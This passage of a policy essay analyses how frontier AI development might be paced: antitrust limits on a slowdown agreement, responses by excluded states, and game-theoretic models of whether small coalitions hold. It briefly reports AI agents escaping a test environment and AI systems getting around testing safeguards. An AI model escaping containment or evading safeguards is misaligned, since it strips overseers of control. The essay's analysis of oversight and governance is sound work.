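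A penalty is the hardest part to arrange privately. Members of the Frontier Model Forum could expel a company that cheated, but the company would lose little. They could sign a contract to slow down that required any company that broke it to pay the others damages, but the contract would be strong evidence in an antitrust case.

### Why slowing together may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, which means that a good motive is no defence. These include price-fixing and bare agreements among competitors to limit output, such as steelmakers agreeing to make less steel. Holland & Knight warns that a court could see an agreement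 to improve AI models more slowly in the same way.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument for limiting competition. The engineers' society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the Court would not accept that competition itself was the danger. Amodei makes a similar argument when he says that a commercial race makes the risks of AI worse. The wording of an agreement would therefore matter a great deal. Companies that invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable are in a much better legal position than companies that promise to slow down together.

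Current and former officials doubt that the developers need an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, as saying that the law does not prohibit legitimate safety work. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, offered to meet with any frontier laboratory that has a specific concern. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been talking to Anthropic and Google DeepMind about safety for several weeks and did not need a waiver. But according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, those talks appear to concern cooperation on safety rather than slowing development. The officials and Lehane are probably right that developers can share test results without an exemption, but that does not settle whether rivals may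 agree on how fast to develop AI.

Several legal routes exist, and most of them stop short of pace:

| Route | What it would cover | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department review of a specific plan | The department's own intentions towards that plan | Lawsuits by private parties |
| Guidance like the 2014 statement on cybersecurity | Sharing technical information about threats | Pace, output and release dates |
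| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Partial protection for joint research | Promises to do less research |
| Banks–Schiff proposal in Congress | Sharing information on loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese theft of data | Agreements to slow down |
| Waiver or exemption for pacing | Whatever Congress or the agencies allow | Whether they will grant it |
| A legal speed limit | Pace, for every company under the law | Companies in other countries |

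Developers also have less antitrust guidance than they used to. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the outgoing Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and the agencies had not replaced them by July 2026. But Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than people assume.

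The scope of the exemption that companies want is unclear. Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. A pace agreement would need the broader exemption, because companies would have to be allowed to slow down together, not just discuss safety.

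The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) notes that by November someone had sued over alleged coordination among leading developers to slow AI. Private plaintiffs can sue for three times the damage they suffered, even if the Justice Department has a friendly attitude.

A legal speed limit avoids most of these difficulties, because a company can obey it without agreeing on anything with its rivals. Competitors are also allowed to lobby for a law together. Amodei's move from a waiver in September towards legislation in November therefore makes legal sense, though legislation requires a Congress willing to act.

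The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026. Axios described the investigation as an AI safety inquiry that began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so it can't have started as a response to Amodei's request for a waiver. Separately, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told an audience in Washington that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at once, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He stressed that this was his personal opinion.

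### Who gains from a slower race

Ferguson suspects that the leading companies want barriers that keep newcomers out. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, likewise objected to a few "commercially aligned companies" writing the rules under an antitrust waiver. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes the plan as a way to raise rivals' costs. Anthropic accepts evaluators voluntarily, then asks the state to impose them on competitors that may find them harder to afford. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse".

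A rule can protect a company even if its leaders honestly believe in it, so their sincerity does not rebut this charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to go public. The companies are also less separate than they look. The newsletter aicentral puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at about 27 percent, and Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic. It also discusses Project Glasswing, a group Anthropic set up to find security flaws in critical infrastructure. Members got exclusive access to a model that Anthropic described as far stronger than any public one, so membership had commercial value as well as a safety purpose.

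How much pacing protects the leaders depends on the rule. A fixed ceiling on capability would hurt them most, because they would have to stop while everyone behind them caught up. A limit on the rate of progress would keep the leading company in front, because every company could improve only so much each year. Audits and risk reports take up a larger share of a small company's budget than of a large one's. A law could exempt companies below the frontier, and Anthropic's 14-day rule applies only to models that advance it. Such an exemption would answer most of Gomez's complaint until a newcomer reached the frontier, where it would face the same limits as companies that got there before the limits existed.

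Critics also question whether the danger requires any of this. The July agents escaped from a badly configured test environment with safeguards deliberately switched off, and Il Foglio asks whether certified containment, quick incident reports and full civil liability would be enough. These measures would probably have prevented much of what happened. They would be less effective against the recursive self-improvement that worries Amodei, which involves models that people may understand too poorly to contain. But his argument depends heavily on his forecast of 6 to 12 months, and Il Foglio complains that he does not explain how he reached it.

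The developers also answer to no electorate. Amodei accepts part of this objection, writing that society must have a say and that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam thinks that handing the decision to a regulator does not solve the problem, because officials who can stop AI development also need someone to control them. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes giving the decision to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the laboratories and national governments. An assembly would have a better claim than six executives to speak for other people, but it would need a government to enforce its decisions.

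### Private inspectors with a public licence

Dean Ball proposed a compromise between self-regulation and a government regulator in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers who met them. Joining would be voluntary, and a company would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models only while it stayed certified.

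This would supply the penalty that the Forum, the Seoul commitments and the accord all lack, and private bodies could probably update their standards faster than Congress. But certifiers might compete for customers by being lenient, so the government would have to be willing to withdraw a licence. The reward is also controversial. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as saying that complying with AI legislation should not shield companies from liability. Ball's certificates concern whether a company is careful, so they would limit its speed only if the standards did.

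### Companies and governments that will not slow down

Meta signed the accord but has not joined the call for the industry to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg suggested in mid-September that a general slowdown was unnecessary, noting that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety concerns. After the signing, he called the accord's controls and audits "a significant positive step". He has consistently held that each company should decide for itself when to wait, but a pace agreement is meant to cover the case where one company decides not to.

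Nvidia has a more direct interest, because limiting training compute would limit demand for its chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, complained in June 2025 that Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Huang also signed the accord, which does not limit anyone's chip purchases.

Trump dismissed fear of AI as a "hoax" within days of Amodei's September essay. According to the newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Beijing called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run Global Times described it as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly and shut China out of AI governance. Amodei had made that reading easy by promising that a coordinated pace would not sacrifice "the United States’ lead in AI". A Chinese developer signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, but all six companies in the White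 House accord are American.

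## How the states left out have responded

Countries without a frontier developer had no company to send to the White House signing. A few months earlier, in June 2026, the US government had also issued a directive barring foreign nationals, including their citizens, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most advanced models. Fortune (2026) reported the next month that Anthropic had suspended both models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls before restoring access. Americans therefore lost access too, probably because a company that sells over the internet can't easily check every user's nationality. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

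The European AI Forum's *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026), an industry press release of 14 June, demanded an immediate summit on AI sovereignty and complained that Europe "relies on US providers and hopes it will be fine". European AI companies would gain from a policy of AI sovereignty, and the interruption was short. But a government can impose an export control without the consent of the countries whose people lose the product, and the next one could last longer or come during a trade dispute.

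### A call from twenty countries

On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal at United Nations headquarters in New York. The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, cites recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), lists 22 leaders from 20 countries behind the appeal.

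The signatory countries were Finland, Norway, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Both Finland's president and prime minister signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission.

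The Call asks developers for mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators given enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to trusted evaluation. Its largest request is that UN members explore an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Even if the Call succeeded, this institution would be much weaker than the Council in MIRI's draft treaty, which could stop a training run and not just convene states.

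The Call is not binding and does not define the thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil did not sign at the launch, but the Call remains open to other governments.

France made its own attempt seven weeks later, on 9 November, when President Macron brought governments and companies together for a "Paris call for AI safety and security". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and counts ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) counts seven. Five of the six governments had already signed the September Call, so the companies' signatures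 were the main new element. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong, but the French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not join.

The Paris format lets excluded states deal directly with American developers when the US government won't take part. But a promise from Anthropic to a foreign government would not survive another directive like the one in June.

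### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives all governments a place to discuss it. The first Dialogue was scheduled for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva, according to UN Today, which wrote that a binding global regime "isn't imminent" because the UN needs consensus among states with competing interests. The Panel's first thematic brief, released on the day of the Finnish-Norwegian Call, covers AI safety and the risk of losing human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

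Donald Trump answered the next day, telling the General Assembly that his government would reject any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) describes a debate in which most other speakers wanted more oversight, though for different reasons. Brazil's president, Lula, accused a handful of technology companies of bypassing the UN and its Panel. Macron wanted every region to have its own computing power and the ability to audit the models it uses, and said France would join the race to build frontier AI. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, worried more about who would share in the benefits, and promised a global AI hub that would bring in development banks. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that the heads of leading AI firms then asked the UN to set controls on their technology.

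Their request changed little. General Assembly resolutions don't bind states, the United States can veto any binding Security Council resolution, and a treaty without the United States wouldn't cover most frontier developers. Trump objected to an authority in which every other country would have a seat, but later the same week he agreed to the dialogue on AI with Xi.

The Panel may still be useful to governments that have no laboratory of their own. Those governments could judge a developer's safety claims, or an American-Chinese agreement, against an assessment that neither the American government nor the companies wrote.

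### China's organisation for everyone else

China has gone furthest in offering the states left out a seat in an international AI body. It proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists China, Russia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan among the 29 countries that signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. By November, WAICO had 37 members, mostly from the Global South and now including Brazil, Malaysia and Vietnam, according to *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard.

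Chinese accounts of the agreement describe WAICO's aims but not its powers. It is an independent intergovernmental body, headquartered in Shanghai, that is supposed to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. When China first proposed it, the foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said that it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. Such guidelines would not limit what Chinese developers train.

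The day after the signing, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars, and offered to cooperate with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). For Laos, trained engineers and cheap access to good models are probably worth more than a vote on frontier systems that it has no prospect of building.

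At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies." Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) presents the remark as praise for WAICO, but it applies equally to the two-party talks that China opened with the United States two months later. Beijing is not obliged to consult WAICO's other 36 members before making an agreement in those talks. China gains from both arrangements, because WAICO's large membership supports its claim to speak for the Global South and the talks with Washington give it the standing of one of the two governments that matter.

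### What middle powers could withhold

Middle powers are states with economic or diplomatic weight but no frontier AI industry comparable to that of the United States or China. Several make things those two countries cannot do without, above all ASML's chip-printing machines in the Netherlands, TSMC's chips in Taiwan and South Korean memory. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) adds optics, wafers, measuring equipment and chemicals from Europe, Japan and South Korea to this list.

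An embargo on chips would work gradually, because chips already in data centres keep running. If deliveries of new chips stopped completely, the world's AI computing capacity after t years would fall short of its recent 3.3-fold yearly growth by

1 − 3.3^(−t)

This comes to 26 percent after three months, 45 percent after six and 70 percent after a year, ignoring stockpiles and worn-out chips. Every developer in the world would be affected within a few months. Cutting off South Korean memory chips would take effect about as fast, though the American company Micron could replace part of the lost supply.

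Withholding lithography machines would take much longer to have an effect. Chip factories would keep the machines they have, so ending sales would mainly hold back factories due to open a year or more later. ASML could do damage sooner by withdrawing engineers and spare parts, but TSMC and Samsung would be among the first companies hurt, and they are the national champions of Taiwan and South Korea, which the Dutch would want as allies.

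Almost nobody would believe a threat to impose a full embargo on the United States. Taiwan depends on American weapons for its defence against China, South Korea depends on American troops, and both would be shutting down their most important export industry. The Netherlands is freer to act, but ASML's machines contain American components, so Washington could retaliate by stopping their production. The threat has already lost most of its force against China, because ASML has never been allowed to sell its most advanced machines there.

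A threat to refuse something smaller is more credible. American export controls on China work only if Dutch and Japanese suppliers comply, and a government that declined to join the next round would earn money by doing so. But Brookings expects that Washington could respond to an independent middle-power effort with licence conditions on advanced chips, stricter cloud contracts, semiconductor tariffs or pressure through security alliances. It advises middle powers not to use their place in the supply chain as a weapon at all, and to present their mutual dependence as a reason for both sides to show restraint.

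Market access is more usable because governments can restrict it a little at a time. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods, works and services a year, according to Brookings. If they moved 1 percent of that, or €20 billion a year, to European or allied AI, American suppliers would lose the money over several years as contracts came up for renewal. European hospitals and offices would suffer only if the replacements were worse. Banning American AI outright would be foolish because it would harm Europe in the same way the June directive did.

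Energy puts a few countries in a strong position, but that position weakens once a data centre is built. Chatham House regards the United Arab Emirates, the first foreign partner in the American Stargate data-centre project, as having chosen to align with the United States from a position of strength. The Emirates could switch off a data centre in minutes, but investors would then not build another there, and most AI computing power is in the United States. Energy is a source of dependence for Europe and Japan.

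Talent is the hardest asset for these states to withhold. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that includes people who left for California years ago. A democracy can't order them home. The Initiative thinks an inspiring project could attract them, but building one would take years. An American rule that kept foreign researchers away from the best models might do more to bring them back.

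### Two views of pooling

All this would count for more if middle powers acted together. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged them to do so at Davos in early 2026, warning that countries without a seat at the table would end up on the menu. Gideon Rachman was more pessimistic in his column after the Shenzhen summit, published in Spanish by Búsqueda as *Las limitaciones del plan de las potencias medias*. He credits middle powers with some achievements, such as paying for Ukraine's defence after American money stopped and, in the case of Britain, Japan and Italy, developing a fighter aircraft together. But he sees little chance that they will catch up in AI. Investors valued Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, at about $24 billion. They valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, more than sixty times as much, when it went public in November.

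Rachman also doubts that anyone can speak for the middle powers. For talks on Ukraine, the Europeans proposed a team from five countries and two EU institutions. Relations between Japan and South Korea have long been difficult, and India would object to being called a middle power.

The September paper from Brookings agrees that no middle power can match the United States or China. It recommends a narrower effort it calls modular sovereignty, in which countries would share the expensive parts, such as large training runs, computing power and testing, and keep control of what they build on top. They would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where a buyer may care more about who controls a system than about having the most capable model. The first project could grow out of Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors that is developing models for robots and factories.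 Members would get access in proportion to what they contributed, and major decisions would need a supermajority.

Brookings compares two earlier European projects to show what this would take. Airbus had its own balance sheet, a product to deliver and binding orders from airlines. Gaia-X, a plan for a European cloud, had a standards association and little capital, and never produced a rival to the American cloud companies.

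Cost is a serious obstacle. Brookings thinks a credible effort would take several hundred billion dollars over several years. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories". It is offering as much as €10 billion of public money and hopes private investors will add €20 billion. The full €30 billion would be about 5 percent of what five American companies may spend this year, and the first sites won't open until about mid-2028. Noetra plans to run on roughly 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the US government could still interrupt its supply.

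Others are more ambitious. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that pooled computing power in Europe and other middle powers would probably be enough to produce frontier models within a few years, though keeping up would take much more investment. France, Germany and the European Commission announced a non-profit European Frontier AI Initiative, planned to start in early 2026. CFG, a think tank, welcomed it but warned that its success would depend on execution. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) takes a position closer to that of Brookings and considers full AI independence unattainable.

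Rachman is pessimistic about whether middle powers can escape dependence, while the Brookings plan aims to make that dependence less dangerous, so the two disagree less than their tone suggests. The plan could well keep a hospital running through another suspension. But it would give Japan or Germany no influence over what OpenAI trains next, and Rachman's pessimism on that point is hard to rebut.

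### Room between two rivals

The United States and China compete for customers, which gives other countries leverage, because a country that can turn to either is harder to pressure. The Carnegie Endowment argued in July 2025 that American policy had mostly overlooked countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, which might therefore ignore American complaints about their technology ties. Hass (2025), a former White House official who worked on China, advises Southeast Asian countries to stay between the two powers. He admits that this will be uncomfortable but thinks aligning exclusively with one would be more dangerous.

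Many governments already behave this way. The Standard reports that, within days of signing the San Francisco Declaration, Australia agreed to an AI dialogue with China and Singapore's prime minister talked with Chinese leaders about cooperating on AI in healthcare and manufacturing. Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica and also signed the September Call. Eurasia Review's *A New Yalta?* (2026) doubts that the Shenzhen powers could maintain joint control for long, because they lack a shared idea of world order and don't trust one another enough.

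China's open models are the most useful result of this rivalry for outsiders. A company that loses access to an American model can download a Chinese one that is some months behind it and run it on its own machines, where no later directive can take it away. Brookings recommends keeping open models ready for this purpose.

Competition for customers does not rule out collusion. The United States and the Soviet Union competed for client states and still submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Rivalry helps outsiders bargain over price and access, but it gives them much less say over how powerful or safe the models are. It would also stop helping them wherever the two governments found a common interest. For example, if the Dialogue took up Bessent's idea of keeping cyber and biological weapons capabilities from non-state actors, the two governments might jointly limit the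 publication of powerful models' weights. Such limits could make everyone safer, but they would also take away the outsiders' best fallback.

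## Whether a small group would hold together

The United States and China could limit what other countries do with AI only as long as they kept their promises to each other, and the same is true of allies and companies. Of the seven arrangements below, three have a record to judge, and four are new or have not been put into effect.

| Case | Members | What they decide | Checking | Penalty for cheating | Duration | Cause of failure |
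|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert of Europe | Four great powers, five from 1818 | Borders, wars and revolutions | Ambassadors, and armies that anyone could see | Isolation or war | 1815 to about 1854 | Crimean War, after the founders had gone |
| Superpower arms control | United States and Soviet Union, later Russia | Numbers and types of nuclear weapons | Satellites, later inspectors too | A renewed arms race | 1972 to 2026, through several treaties | Shifts in relative power, then a breakdown in relations |
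| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 191 states have joined, five with special rights | Who may have nuclear weapons | International inspectors | Sanctions and great-power pressure | Since 1970 | None yet, but enforcement is weaker |
| US–China Dialogue | United States and China | When to warn each other of AI incidents | None announced | None | Since September 2026 | Untested |
| MIRI's draft treaty | United States and China decide, others may join | Limits on training and research | Inspectors, chip registers, intelligence services | Sanctions, sabotage or military strikes | Until superintelligence is safe, perhaps decades | Untested |
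| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, with 52 percent for the United States | How to build and use AGI | Checks on large training runs | Loss of profits, chips and AI trade | Interim terms until five years after AGI, or 2045 | Untested |
| White House accord | Six American companies | Safety controls and audits | An auditor that each company chooses | None in law | Since September 2026 | Untested |

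The historical record does not show that smaller groups hold together better. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted longest and has by far the most members, though it recognizes only five of them as nuclear-weapon states. Superpower arms control involved only two governments and still lapsed. In all three older cases, a member that cheated for a few months could gain something but not a permanent advantage, so the others had time to respond. They might not have that time with superintelligence.

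### Why fewer members should help

The economist Mancur Olson gave the best-known argument for small groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a benefit reaches everyone, including those who did not help provide it, each member is tempted to let the others do the work. Nobody notices one more shirker in a large group, but in a small group one member may gain so much that it would provide the benefit by itself. But no country could make the world safe from AI by itself, because its rivals would keep building it.

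*The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal, 1985) fits this case better. It responds to the theory that cooperation between states depends on one dominant power, which either provides the common benefit itself or forces the others to contribute. Both versions of that theory assume that states cannot act collectively. Without that assumption, a few large states can provide a common benefit together, because each gains enough to make its own contribution worthwhile if the others contribute too. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* adds that such a group needs not only power but also an institutional arrangement that shapes how its members behave. The US–China Dialogue barely has such an arrangement, since it has no published staff or thresholds.

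*Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) gives three reasons why cooperation is harder in larger groups. First, common interests are harder to find and negotiate when more governments are involved. Many more governments had to understand each other in the summer of 1914 than in the Cuban missile crisis, which involved two. Second, a larger group is more likely to include a member that cares little about the future or is too weak at home to keep its promises. Third, cheating is harder to punish without hurting other members. In a group of two, a government can stop cooperating and hurt only the cheat, but in a group of twenty, doing so also hurts the eighteen others that kept the deal.

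Oye also describes the drawbacks of keeping a group small. The gains are usually smaller, and outsiders harmed by the agreement may try to undermine it. Some problems can't be solved by a small group. Two countries can open their markets to each other and ignore everyone else, but an embargo fails if a single supplier sells to the target. A coalition that builds AI together resembles the trade deal, while a ban on frontier training is closer to the embargo because one capable outsider can defeat it.

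### A simple model

Suppose each of n members gets 1/n of a prize each period. A member that cheats takes the whole prize for k periods, until the others catch it cheating, and gets nothing afterwards. Let δ be the weight a member gives to the next period, so δ = 0.9 means a prize next period is worth 90 percent of the same prize now.

Keeping the agreement forever is worth (1/n) / (1 − δ). Cheating is worth

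1 + δ + … + δ^(k−1) = (1 − δ^k) / (1 − δ)

Cooperation therefore pays only if

δ^k ≥ 1 − 1/n

If the others catch a cheat after one period, two members need a δ of at least 0.5 and five members need 0.8. A smaller share makes the whole prize more tempting. Slower detection raises the minimum for everyone:

| Periods before detection | 2 members | 3 members | 5 members | 15 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
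| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Small groups therefore have an advantage when cheating is hard to detect. For any value of δ, a group of two can tolerate a detection delay about three times as long as a group of five can, and about ten times as long as a group of fifteen can. If a period is a month and δ is 0.95, a group of two can tolerate about 13 months of undetected cheating, a group of five a little over four months, and a group of fifteen about six weeks.

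But n is the number of parties that could take the prize, which can differ from the number with a vote. Giving Kenya a seat on a council would not make it able to train a superintelligence. The model supports keeping the number of frontier developers small, but not restricting decisions to the same small group. Oye's point about slow negotiations does support restricting them.

### When one cheat can win permanently

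The model assumes that the others can always take the prize away from a cheat. Suppose instead that cheating wins permanently with probability q, and that failure leaves the cheat with nothing. An honest member gets 1/n of the prize in every period. A cheat has a chance q of getting all of it in every period. Because δ affects both sides equally, it cancels out, and a member cheats if

q > 1/n

Two equal members hold together only while neither thinks its chance of winning by cheating exceeds 50 percent. The limit is 20 percent with five members and about 7 percent with fifteen. These limits stay the same even if cheating takes a long secret project, because the cheat can keep collecting its share as a member while it works.

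In the original model, a patient member stays honest because it would lose future benefits if others retaliated. A superintelligence that no rival could resist would make retaliation impossible, so patience would no longer help. Oye similarly argues that repeated games encourage cooperation only if one round does not change the rules of the next. A surprise attack that disarms the other side breaks that condition. If players know which round is the last, nobody has a reason to cooperate in it, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Oye thinks this problem matters little between states because governments rarely know when the last round will come. But two governments that both expected superintelligence by a certain year would have a fairly good idea of when that was.

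Inspectors would then have to stop attempts to cheat before they succeeded. Suppose a completed project would win permanently four times in five. To bring the chance that an attempt wins permanently (q) down to 1/n in a group of n members, inspectors would have to stop at least three in eight attempts if the group had two members, and three in four if it had five.

Fear that others will cheat makes each member more likely to cheat. If a member thinks there is a probability h that someone else will cheat first and leave it with nothing, keeping the agreement is worth only (1 − h)/n to it, where n is the number of members. With two members and an h of 0.4, each will cheat once its own chance of winning by cheating exceeds 30 percent, even if both prefer the agreement.

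Whether a small group would hold together depends on whether anyone could win the AI race permanently. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites work that challenges the assumption that someone could. If a lead in AI fades as rivals copy it, the original model applies and a small group has a decent chance of holding together. The claim that superintelligence would be decisive is therefore awkward for supporters of joint control, because it is one of the main reasons to want an agreement and also the main reason to expect cheating.

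### Models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety developers give up when there is no agreement. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability s, and otherwise its AI causes a disaster for everyone. The teams' enmity, e, measures how bad it is for a team to lose. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

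If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. More teams and more enmity raise the risk, while a higher μ lowers it because cutting corners matters less. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
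| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The case for few teams has an exception, because more teams can lower the risk when each knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the risk is 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. Armstrong and colleagues still think merging teams would be the most useful step.

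The most surprising result from one model of an AI race is that knowing rivals' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. This seems to count against inspections, but the teams in the model act only once and have no agreement to enforce, so they can use the information only to decide how much safety to sacrifice.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite view with a model in which two firms can keep responding to each other. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, while safety research advances at a steady pace. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only if the leading firm moves past the level that safety research has reached. A firm that stops can start again, which it could not do in their earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026).

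When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, they can pace themselves, and endless racing is no longer stable. In between, both racing and pacing are stable, so a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. In one example, a leader whose rival would never slow down earned slightly less by slowing down than by racing (0.340 versus 0.345 per unit of its initial profit), which made slowing down alone irrational.

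Fudenberg and Koh then consider what happens if firms can hide new models for a time before releasing them. When the danger is moderate, pacing survives only if this delay stays below a limit, because otherwise a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. Information about a rival is therefore useful when it can help enforce an agreement. The limit is very sensitive to danger. If the rate of disaster is constant once a firm passes the safe level, and the other values match those in one of their examples, raising that rate from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest tolerable delay about seven times longer. They suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay, and that the results might also apply to the United States and China.

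A threat to resume racing can also fail because the race would be too dangerous. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a scenario in which a race that began at the start of a pause would carry an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. If the other side broke out of the pause, the leader would rather keep waiting than join that race, so its threat to restart is not credible. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk has fallen enough for the leader to carry out the threat, and an agreement can last until month 10.4 at the baseline cost of monitoring. If the assumed danger is lower, an agreement can last only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. The dates depend on invented inputs, but the problem is real, because a threat to race can sustain an agreement only if the race is safe enough that members would be willing to join it.

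*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing laboratories that take 18 months to get from an AI that automates programming research to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common limit on the share of computing power they spend on research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are assumptions. The model's comparisons are more informative. Competition for first place explains most of the extra risk, more laboratories make each one race harder in his main case, and one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. In his model, the White House accord would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from speeding up.

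### Where the models mislead

My worked example and most of these models assume equal members. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also assumes two equal players, though it acknowledges that the real race may include private companies and smaller states. The United States has about seven times as much computing power as China, so an equal split would not keep it in the agreement, but an unequal one might. Each member stays honest if its share is at least as large as its chance of winning by cheating. If America's chance is 60 percent and China's is 30, America could take between 60 and 70 percent and China the rest. If each had a 60 percent chance when cheating alone, no division would work, because the shares would have to add up to at least 120 percent.

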